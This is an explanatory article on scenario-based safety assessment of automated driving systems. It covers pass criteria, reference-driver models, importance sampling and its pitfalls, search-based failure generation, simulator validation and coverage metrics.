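*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) notes that regulations often supply both the measure and the threshold for passing a test. Where no regulation does, the obvious criterion, "no collision", fails every car in a scenario where none could have stopped, which Li and colleagues call a false rejection. They argue that this often happens when testers create extreme situations without checking how hard the vehicle can brake or accelerate. The green-light test has the opposite problem, false acceptance, because the car can pass without demonstrating any ability.

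Testers can use physics to rule out some collisions that were impossible to avoid. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) applies a rule of thumb to the last two seconds before a collision to check whether a generic controller had enough room or time to avoid it. The rule assumes braking at 6.5 m/s² and a safety margin of 1.5 metres. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and they describe the result as only weak evidence that the driving system has a correctable fault.

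Another option is to compare the system with a model of a good driver. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a collision against the system only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same scenario. They trained a program to steer other vehicles into conflict with a simulated self-driving system, then checked the collisions against three models of such a driver.

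With the main model, which comes from a UN regulation, 88.7% of the collisions were avoidable. The figure was 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with a third model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three models, and 2.2% under none. For the remaining 24%, whether the collision counts as a system failure depends on which model the tester chose.

Checking whether collisions were avoidable removes many apparent failures. For the best earlier scenario generator that Xiao and colleagues tested, the avoidable share was about half as high under the UN model. A high collision rate in generated scenarios, such as those of Tu, Niu and Zhang, is therefore weak evidence about a driving system until someone checks how many of the collisions the system could have avoided.

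An unavoidable collision can still be useful in a test that measures severity. If a car travelling at 50 km/h has a pedestrian ten metres ahead and brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If it doesn't brake, it hits them at 50 km/h. A criterion based on the risk of injury distinguishes these results, which a criterion based only on collisions treats as equal.

### Waymo's attentive driver

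Kusano and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a large testing programme that uses both a reference driver and a measure of injury. The programme covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as by running a red light, and that require urgent braking or swerving.

Waymo's engineers began by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and road features. They removed combinations that fell outside the ODD or could not lead to a conflict. They then compared the rest with crash databases and recordings of human driving, and added situations from their own test drives. Most of the simulations used sensor data that Waymo had recorded on a test track. For situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, the engineers generated the data artificially.

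The reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), is a computer model of a driver who is always alert and watching the road, which no human manages all the time. Researchers based its response times on recordings of real drivers. For each scenario, they simulated it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then used the best of the three results. This makes the comparison harder for Waymo's system, because a human has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

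The engineers tried not to fill the set with scenarios that NIEON always passes or always fails, because these don't help distinguish good driving from bad. To check, they ran versions of NIEON with faster and slower responses. If the versions' failure rates in a group of scenarios did not differ by a statistically significant amount, they collected more scenarios for that group. They used only NIEON's results for this check, so they could not tailor the set to the strengths of Waymo's system.

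For the launch in San Francisco and Phoenix, the set contained more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Waymo's system had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group on both collisions and serious-injury events, so good results with cars could not make up for poor results with pedestrians. A collision with a child on foot counted as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury was at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult. The system met the criterion.

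Results can still get worse within a group. Before one release, simulated collisions rose in a group of scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car. The new software braked early and hard, whereas the old version had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious, and the group still met the criterion, so the company did no further testing. That decision may have been right, but it relied on human judgement as well as the criterion.

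The engineers also reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over. The scenario set did not cover 106 of them (25%), and Waymo added scenarios for those. Many involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) directly compares Waymo's system with NIEON. Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and put each driver model in the place of the person who had to respond. Waymo's system avoided 12 of 16 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The sample is small, and Kusano and colleagues had already cited the 84% figure in 2022, so the results may describe an older version of Waymo's system.

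In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a reference driver called ReD. It updates its estimate of the situation as events develop and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both, so it doesn't have NIEON's advantage of taking the best of three results. It can also slow down or move over before a conflict begins, as a careful driver would at the crossing.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict: a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. When they tested it with the same settings on a third, in which a car at a junction failed to give way, it reproduced many of the human responses. None of the three conflicts involved a pedestrian, so they provide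 no direct evidence about how well the model represents a driver at a crossing. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, which uses ReD to judge its own cars. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can check the model.

### Typical traffic and difficult cases

Waymo's 13,000 scenarios are not weighted by exposure, meaning how often each one occurs in real use, so Kusano and colleagues do not use them to estimate a crash rate. To estimate one, testers need a test set in which scenarios appear as often as they do on the road, or a way to correct for the difference.

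In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, researchers led by the University of Michigan (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) use both kinds of test. They first test a car on specific skills, such as responding when another car cuts in. They rate each case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard human drivers brake. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and sample the hardest of the rest most densely.

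Their other test puts the car in simulated traffic that behaves like real traffic. Crashes are so rare there that the simulator makes other vehicles behave dangerously more often than they really would. It then corrects the result with a weight:

$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, P(\text{crash} \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one simulated drive, $P(x_i)$ is its probability in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the altered simulation. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre occurs in one drive in 10,000 on the road and one in ten in the simulator. Each simulated crash that follows the manoeuvre then counts as a thousandth of a crash.

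*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed six of 14 skills. It had no collisions in 50 cases where a pedestrian used a marked crossing, but had collisions in 79% of the 33 cases where one crossed elsewhere. In simulated traffic, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

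Since the researchers had removed the impossible cases from the skill tests, the collisions with pedestrians away from crossings are good evidence that Autoware needs work there. But they don't show how often such collisions would happen on the road, because difficult cases are far more common in the tests than in ordinary traffic. For the same reason, passing every skill test wouldn't establish a car's crash rate.

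The traffic test produces a crash rate that applies only to traffic resembling the simulation. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's real rate of 3.00. This agreement is partly a result of the researchers adjusting those drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics. They had no real data for checking the density or speed of the simulated traffic.

A low crash rate can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a scenario involving a pedestrian occurs once in 100 million miles, and the car hits the pedestrian every time. That adds 0.01 crashes per million miles, which would barely change the overall rate. Testing that scenario would reveal the fault on the first run.

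Skipping the easy cases is risky, because a car that handles a hard case may still fail an easier one. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found this inconsistency in most of them. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Their traffic test can catch failures in ordinary driving that their skill tests leave out. Waymo looks for such failures by running new software on recordings of past drives.

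## Which versions of a scenario get tested?

The crossing without signals has 1,024 concrete versions if analysts allow four values for each of its five variables. With ten values each it has 100,000, and with ten variables instead of five it has ten billion. This exponential growth makes it infeasible to run every version, as *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* (2026) points out. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tested emergency braking for a pedestrian in a detailed simulator, and each test took about 30 seconds. At that speed, one computer would need about nine hours for the 1,024 versions, five weeks for the 100,000 and 9,500 years for the ten billion.

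Which versions of a scenario testers should run depends on what they want to know. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. A method that works well for one aim can be useless for another.

### Grids and random draws

A grid is easy to explain and repeat, and it shows roughly where the car starts to fail, but it can miss failures between its points. The share of grid points that fail is also a poor measure of real risk, because a quarter of the 1,024 versions have heavy rain and a quarter take place on an unlit street at night, regardless of how often those conditions occur in real driving. Combinatorial testing needs fewer runs, since it covers every pair of values instead of every full combination, but it doesn't account for how often conditions occur either.

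If testers instead draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in real use, the share that fails is an estimate of the probability of failure. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares this method with dividing the tests among logical scenarios and finds that neither is always better at revealing faults.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of driving is on open road and 10% is at crossings, and testers have 100 runs. If the car fails in 1% of crossing scenarios and nowhere else, testers have a 10% chance of finding the fault by drawing scenarios at random from this mix, and a 39% chance by assigning 50 runs to each type of road. If the car instead fails in 1% of open-road scenarios and nowhere else, the chance is 60% with random draws and still 39% with the even split.

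Analysts can also select test cases from recorded driving. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, chose 118 cases from 55,920 ordinary driving segments and 90 crashes, all recorded in a large US study of human drivers. Their method spreads the cases out to include rare situations, then weights them so that the set resembles the full pool. They wanted a small set because rebuilding each case is expensive. Track tests, for instance, require dummy vehicles that a car can safely hit.

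The method compares segments by 48 features, which describe the car's own motion and the position and speed of the nearest vehicle. None of them describes light or rain, so the 118 cases may represent traffic well and still leave out the conditions in which a camera fails.

### The cost of waiting for a rare failure

Suppose the car fails in one of every 10,000 encounters at the crossing, so the failure probability $\mu$ is 0.0001. Testers want to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%, which means that the typical random error is a tenth of the true value. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, give the variance of one plain run, divided by the squared mean, as $(1-\mu)/\mu$. For $n$ independent runs, this gives:

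$$\text{relative standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu\, n}}, \qquad n = \frac{0.9999}{0.0001 \times 0.1^2} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

Those million runs would contain about 100 failures. At 30 seconds per run, they would take nearly a year. The number of runs needed rises quickly for rarer failures and tighter estimates. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives a figure of ten billion runs for a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 1%.

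Importance sampling, the method behind Liu and colleagues' traffic test, reduces this cost. In general form, the estimator is:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, f(x_i), \qquad w(x_i) = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is 1 if the car fails in scenario $x_i$ and 0 if it passes. As before, the weight $w(x_i)$ is the scenario's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test.

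Suppose the testers choose $q$ so that the car fails in one run in ten, and that every failure has the same weight. That weight must be 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001. The variance of one run divided by the squared mean is now 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the testers need:

$$n = \frac{9}{0.1^2} = 900$$

They would expect 90 failures. Weighting each one by a thousandth gives the correct failure rate, $90 \times 0.001 / 900 = 0.0001$. The work takes seven and a half hours instead of a year. Without the weights, they would conclude that the car fails in a tenth of all encounters. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that probabilities from an accelerated process may mislead in this way.

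Equal weights are the best case for a given failure rate. To get close to them, testers must already know roughly where the car fails and how often each kind of failure occurs on the road. They often learn this from a simpler stand-in for the car. If the stand-in fails in different situations from the real system, the resulting set of scenarios is poor. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) tries to correct this by adapting the set as results come in. With very few tests, the estimate may not get close to the true value, according to *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024).

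*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends importance sampling or splitting when tests run the car's full software. In splitting, testers start with ordinary runs, keep those that come closest to a collision, and restart several copies of each from that point. If there are four successive levels of danger, the last of which is a collision, and a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level, the estimated probability of a collision is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

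### How the estimate goes wrong

The weights depend on $p$, the analysts' model of exposure, so an error in $p$ makes the result wrong too. Suppose the car fails only in heavy rain after dark. The analysts know that 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain and 20% after dark, so they multiply the two and get 1%. If heavy rain in that town falls mostly at night, the true share might be 3%, and their estimate of the failure probability will be a third of the true value. More runs would make them more confident in the estimate without correcting the error.

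Data from self-driving cars already in service may not fix this. Feng Guo, one of Qian's co-authors, points out in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) that companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. An exposure model based on those streets would underestimate how often difficult situations occur elsewhere.

A failure region that the sampler rarely reaches is harder to notice. Suppose the car's failure rate of one in 10,000 encounters has two causes. In six of every 100,000 encounters, the car fails to detect someone in heavy rain. In four of every 100,000, a child turns back into its path. The analysts know only about the rain, so their sampler produces rain failures in one run in ten and child failures in one run in a million.

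More than 99.9% of 900-run campaigns contain no child failure. In those campaigns, the estimate is near 0.006%, which is 40% too low, with an apparent relative standard error of about 10%. In the rare campaign with a child failure, that single run has a weight of 40 and pushes the estimate above 4%, more than 400 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average across all possible campaigns, but a developer runs only one.

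*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves this effect mathematically. If all the samples land near one group of failures, the result looks precise but the estimate stays too low. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) sets out a basic requirement of importance sampling, that every scenario in which the car can fail must have some chance of being selected. The child scenario meets that requirement, so meeting it isn't enough in practice.

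As a precaution, testers can take some draws from the ordinary exposure model. If they take a tenth, no weight can exceed ten. A child failure would still appear in only about one campaign in 230, so the precaution limits the size of the error without revealing its cause. It also works less well when the sampler makes a new choice at every moment of a drive, because the weights multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000.

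Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures. If the boundary is too wide, the bound is higher than necessary but still correct. Their guarantee requires that making a failing scenario more extreme never turns it into a pass. Walking speed at the crossing doesn't meet this requirement, because a pedestrian who walks faster may be out of the car's path before the car arrives.

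### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next. In optimisation, the program scores every scenario by how close it came to a failure, then slightly changes the most dangerous ones and runs the new versions. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) searched around near misses and exposed 129% more failures than a random method and 38% more than an existing failure predictor.

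Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A learning program controls the surroundings, including how the pedestrian moves, and receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for every improbable step. It should therefore choose a pedestrian who hesitates over one who sprints into the road. Learned adversarial traffic starts from real driving. Xiao and colleagues first trained a model to reproduce the movements of recorded vehicles, then trained it further to close in on the car under test.

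In a November 2026 study, Sorokin and colleagues tested Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, two open-source driving systems that researchers also run on real vehicles. In the pedestrian scenario, an evolutionary search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. Running every test in a detailed simulator is slow, so they trained a classifier to predict when a simpler, faster simulator would give the same result as the detailed one, and used the detailed one for the rest.

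They compared this method, SimFusion, with searches that used only one simulator and with a search that used a "surrogate", a model that predicts a scenario's result without running it. They ran each search six times, and the whole study took more than 27,000 simulations. The table gives the average number of failures per search, after confirmation in the detailed simulator:

| Method | Autoware Mini, pedestrian | Autoware Mini, car cutting in | FrenetiX, motorway |
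|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

These failures include more than collisions. In the pedestrian scenario, the car failed if it was still moving within a metre of the person, and FrenetiX could fail by not reaching its goal. All four methods used the same evolutionary search, so the study shows the benefit of combining simulators but not whether this search works better than drawing scenarios at random.

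*Teach-to-Crash* used language models to search for collisions with the autopilot built into the CARLA simulator. One model wrote scenarios with two other cars, and a stronger one gave it new directions when progress stalled. With the autopilot driving at up to 60 mph, ten searches produced 4,093 collisions in 4,493 scenarios, or 91%. The collision rate was 78% for a genetic algorithm and 52% for ChatScene, an earlier language-model method.

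None of these percentages is a crash rate. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) explain in *ScenicProver* that a search for counterexamples gives no guarantee about how probable failure is in a given environment. Reweighting the results afterwards can't produce a crash rate, because the search kept no record of how much more often it chose each scenario than that scenario occurs in practice.

### Different failures or the same one again?

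Once a search finds a failure, it tends to produce many close copies. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in the slight rotation of a piece of luggage. A developer who fixes the fault behind one such scene will probably fix them all.

Sorokin and colleagues checked for this by grouping similar failures. In the pedestrian scenario, the surrogate search found more than twice as many failures as the search in the detailed simulator, but they fell into only 11% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed-simulator search. SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups. The groups include only failures that these methods found, so the percentages don't account for kinds of failure that all of them missed.

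*Teach-to-Crash* reports an average of 404 distinct failures per search. It measures difference by the positions and speeds of the other cars, but collisions that differ in both can have the same cause. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines causes directly. In 95.9% of the collisions of a driving model called DiffusionDrive, and 95.8% of those of a second model, the model had detected the vehicle it hit. Better detection would therefore have prevented few of these crashes, even if the cars' positions and speeds differed from one crash to the next.

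### Could it happen, and could the car have avoided it?

Developers learn very little about real roads from a collision with a vehicle that moves in physically impossible ways. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the attacking vehicle's movements were plausible, using limits on its acceleration, its sideways acceleration and how abruptly its acceleration changed. With their own method, the vehicle exceeded a limit in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13%, 36% and 73% for three other methods.

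A crash scenario must be physically plausible, but that is not enough. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) requires realism in how each crash develops before impact and in the mix of crash types across the set. A search could produce a thousand believable crashes that are all sudden cut-ins, even though real crashes also happen at junctions and in queues.

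The share of collisions that are avoidable also varies widely. The UN driver model classed 88.7% of the collisions generated by Xiao and colleagues' method as avoidable, but only 7% of those from one earlier generator. The figure for Xiao and colleagues' method fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, partly because the model driver can only brake, and a driver there may need to steer. All the road users in their tests were vehicles, so the results don't cover pedestrians.

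Whether a collision counts as avoidable also depends heavily on speed. *Teach-to-Crash* classed 39.8% of collisions as avoidable when the autopilot's target speed was 60 mph and 80.3% when it was 48 mph, though the share of scenarios that ended in a collision hardly changed. Its rule requires about 57 metres of clear road to stop from 60 mph and 37 metres from 48 mph, which probably explains much of the difference. The rule considers only the last two seconds, and a careful driver might have slowed down long before then, so the lower figure is not evidence that the faster car is safer.

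### What a simulator leaves out

Sorokin and colleagues' simple simulator gives the driving software the exact position of every obstacle and uses a simplified model of how the car moves. Their detailed simulators model the car's physics more fully, and the one for Autoware Mini also generates LiDAR readings. The simple and detailed simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. When the researchers reran a sample of pedestrian scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

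Even a detailed simulator differs greatly from a real street. A real sensor produces noise that varies with temperature, dirt and age. A shop window can reflect a pedestrian who is standing somewhere else, and a wet road can scatter a LiDAR beam so that little of it returns to the sensor.

An error in simulated road friction can change a test result from fail to pass. The 12-metre stopping distance from 50 km/h assumes a dry road. On a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the car needs 19 metres. If the pedestrian is 15 metres away, a simulator that uses dry-road friction will report a pass even though the real car would hit the pedestrian on the wet road.

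People are probably the hardest part to simulate, because they react to the car. A simulated pedestrian may start crossing when the car is a fixed distance away and walk at a fixed speed whatever the car does, while a real one may see the car slow down and speed up to get across, or stop and wave it on. The same simplification affects judgements about whether a crash was avoidable. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the car under test with a careful driver, the other vehicle kept to its original path, even if a real driver would have responded to the earlier braking.

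### Checking the simulator against the track

To check whether a simulator is credible, testers run the same concrete scenarios on a track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. They measure the car's starting speed, the road's friction and the dummy's movements, enter those values into the simulator and compare the results. A matching pass or fail result is weak evidence, because a simulated car that detects the dummy too early and brakes too gently may still stop in the right place. Testers therefore also compare when the car first detects the dummy, when it starts to brake and how quickly it slows.

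Real runs of the same scenario vary, so testers need to repeat each scenario and compare the spread of results as well as the average. They should also hold back some track data when they tune the simulator, since it will naturally match the data used to tune it. Good agreement on a dry track in daylight doesn't justify using the simulator for rain at night.

The dummies used in track tests don't hesitate or make eye contact, so testers need recordings from real crossings to check how simulated pedestrians behave. For a component that only interprets images, they can check the simulator without driving. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, for example, compares how the model under test describes a simulated car interior with how it describes a real reconstruction of it.

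The rarer the failures, the more accurate a simulator needs to be. Suppose a simulator wrongly reports a failure in one scenario in 1,000. If the car really fails in one encounter in 10,000, the false failures will outnumber the real ones by about ten to one, and more sampling will not correct the estimate. Testers can learn more from re-running the simulated failures and near misses on the track than from repeating ordinary runs there, because those are the scenarios in which a small simulator error changes whether the car passes.

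## What does a coverage figure measure?

Testers usually report how much they have tested as a percentage. If they ran all 1,024 versions of the crossing without signals, they could report 100%. But none of those versions includes the child who hesitates and runs back, because the analysts did not define a variable for hesitation.

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, separate coverage from completeness. Coverage is the share of a described set of conditions or scenarios that the tests have reached, and testers can calculate it. Completeness is a yes-or-no question of whether the description captures every relevant driving situation well enough. At the crossing, the tests cover everything in the description, but the description is incomplete.

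### Arguing that a description is complete

Glasmacher and colleagues present their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format for safety arguments. The main goal is to show that a scheme for sorting traffic into scenario categories is complete. Analysts split this into smaller goals and explain why meeting them would be enough. They then look for evidence against each step, such as a recorded situation that fits none of the categories.

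Some evidence comes from knowledge of the system. A radar can't detect colour, for example, so a scheme for a car that relies on radar can leave out the colour of other vehicles. Other evidence comes from recorded traffic. The researchers used inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories of road users at four urban junctions in Germany. Their software found 59,253 "base scenarios", each an interaction between two road users. Each second of the recordings belonged to at least one base scenario.

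This is good evidence that the categories account for how people moved at those four junctions, but weak evidence about anywhere else. Glasmacher and colleagues call the dataset far from complete for a reasonable ODD. They also assumed a car that responds only to the movements of others, and they excluded perception, so their argument does not cover problems such as snow over the road markings. New types of scenario became rarer as the researchers examined more data, but adding a junction with a tram line could introduce several at once.

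A scheme can also pass this check too easily. If one of its categories is "not a vehicle", that category will include a horse, a wheelchair and a rolling tyre, and no recording will reveal a gap. The researchers therefore require rules that define each category by what its members are, so that anything unfamiliar stays unassigned.

### Measuring recorded driving

Many developers draw test scenarios from recorded driving, so they need to know whether the recordings cover the ODD and whether their scenario categories cover the recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose separate metrics for these two questions, which they call type I and type II. A developer needs more data if the recordings leave out parts of the ODD, and may need more categories if parts of the recordings fit none of them.

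They tried the metrics on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They studied each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn, using software to sort what happened around it into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in.

For coverage of the ODD, they attach tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". If there are $k$ tags and $m$ categories, and $N(L,C)$ is the number of scenarios in category $C$ with tag $L$, then:

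$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{Tag}}(n) = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{L}\min\big(N(L,C),\, n\big)}{k \times m \times n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples the analysts want for each combination of tag and category. With 18 tags and ten categories, there are 180 combinations, and the rarest occurred 12 times. Coverage is therefore 100% if $n$ is 10 and below 100% if $n$ is 13.

For coverage of the recordings, the simplest metric looks at moments in time. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all recorded moments, and $M(t)$ is the number of scenarios under way at moment $t$:

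$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{T}}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \min\big(n, M(t)\big)$$

With $n = 1$, the ten categories covered about 75% of moments. In the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or no nearby vehicle fitted a category. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would raise coverage to 100%.

Other metrics look at road users. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of relevant road users and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of those that appear in at least one scenario, the share covered is:

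$$\text{Coverage}_{\text{A}} = \frac{|\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{B}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

A vehicle may be close to the car at one time and belong to a scenario only at another, so de Gelder and colleagues also calculate the share of the relevant time for which each road user is covered. $\mathcal{T}_a$ is the set of moments when road user $a$ is relevant, and $K(a,t)$ is the number of scenarios that include $a$ at moment $t$. The share for one road user is $s_a$, and the metric is the average of these shares:

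$$s_a = \frac{|\{t \in \mathcal{T}_a : K(a,t) \ge 1\}|}{|\mathcal{T}_a|}, \qquad \text{Coverage}_{\text{AT}} = \frac{\sum_{a} s_a}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The categories covered every vehicle that came within ten metres ahead in the same lane. Within 15 metres they missed some, because the second vehicle ahead may be that close in a traffic jam and no category gives it a main role. Coverage fell much further when the researchers included vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

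These gaps are more informative than the jump from 75% to 100%, which came from a category defined by the absence of a vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of any recording. The figure also rises when software detects scenarios that aren't there. More detailed categories help prevent uninformative coverage, but the developer then has to find examples of every tag in each category, which makes full coverage of the ODD harder to reach.

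### Sixteen tests at the crossing

Testers can also measure how many combinations of values their tests include. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of $t$ values that appear in a set. If $t$ is 2, testers count pairs of values, such as heavy rain with an unlit street.

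The crossing has five variables, which form ten pairs. Each pair of variables has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 in all. A single test contains ten of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary to cover all 160. Sixteen are also enough if the testers choose them with an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of values appears equally often. Sloane, in *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays*, lists one of exactly this size. Applied to the crossing, such an array gives these tests:

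| Test | Car speed (km/h) | Walking speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Light | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | Unlit night | None |
| 2 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | Dusk | Heavy |
| 3 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | Daylight | Light |
| 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 50 | Street lamps | Moderate |
| 5 | 30 | 0.5 | 20 | Street lamps | Light |
| 6 | 30 | 1.0 | 10 | Daylight | Moderate |
| 7 | 30 | 1.5 | 50 | Dusk | None |
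| 8 | 30 | 2.5 | 30 | Unlit night | Heavy |
| 9 | 40 | 0.5 | 30 | Dusk | Moderate |
| 10 | 40 | 1.0 | 50 | Unlit night | Light |
| 11 | 40 | 1.5 | 10 | Street lamps | Heavy |
| 12 | 40 | 2.5 | 20 | Daylight | None |
| 13 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | Daylight | Heavy |
| 14 | 50 | 1.0 | 30 | Street lamps | None |
| 15 | 50 | 1.5 | 20 | Unlit night | Moderate |
| 16 | 50 | 2.5 | 10 | Dusk | Light |

No two of these tests share more than one value, so no combination of two or more values ever repeats. That makes the coverage easy to calculate:

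| What the testers count | Number that exist | Number in the 16 tests | Coverage | Fewest tests for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of values | 10 × 4² = 160 | 16 × 10 = 160 | 100% | 16 |
| Triples of values | 10 × 4³ = 640 | 16 × 10 = 160 | 25% | 64 |
| Full combinations | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 1,024 |

A developer could truthfully report 100%, 25% or 1.6% for the same 16 tests.

The difference matters if a failure needs three values together. Suppose that in heavy rain on an unlit street, the car takes 2.5 seconds to detect a pedestrian. Only test 8 has both conditions, with the car travelling at 30 km/h and the pedestrian appearing 30 metres ahead. If the car keeps that speed until it detects the pedestrian and then brakes at 5 m/s² on the wet road, it stops after about 28 metres and passes the test. At 50 km/h it would need 54 metres, more than any distance in the table, and would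 hit the pedestrian. The tests cover every pair of values but don't reveal this fault.

How often this happens depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures and that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. NIST therefore considers covering pairs of values insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six.

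This evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault may depend on an explicit condition such as "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2". A neural network that processes images has no such explicit conditions, and rain, light and distance all change the picture at once, so the limit of six may not apply. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) notes that a fault may occur only when more values combine than the tests were designed to cover, and that testers typically add other methods, such as random testing.

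Some tools merge several kinds of coverage into one score. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, combines the coverage of single values in each dimension $d$ with the coverage of pairs:

$$\text{Cov} = \alpha \sum_d w_d\,\text{Cov}_d + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Cov}_{\text{pair}}$$

The weights $w_d$ sum to one, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between individual values and pairs. At the crossing, four tests can include every individual value but only 40 of the 160 pairs. The combined score is then 62.5% if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 85% if $\alpha$ is 0.8. Anyone comparing two such scores needs to know the weights, including $\alpha$.

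### Changing what counts as the whole

Analysts can also change the figure by redefining the space. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The paper divides each of the system's five variables into intervals, called bins, and counts a combination of bins as covered if at least one data point falls into it.

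The five variables produce 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers ignored the system's previous advisory and the other aircraft's rate of climb, which left 192,000. Their existing data, nearly two million rows, covered 6,455 of these, or 3.36%. They then removed combinations in which the aircraft were moving apart or were too far apart in height to meet in time. That left 76,416, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. Of the original 55 million combinations, the same data could cover at most about 0.1%, because the other aircraft always flew level.

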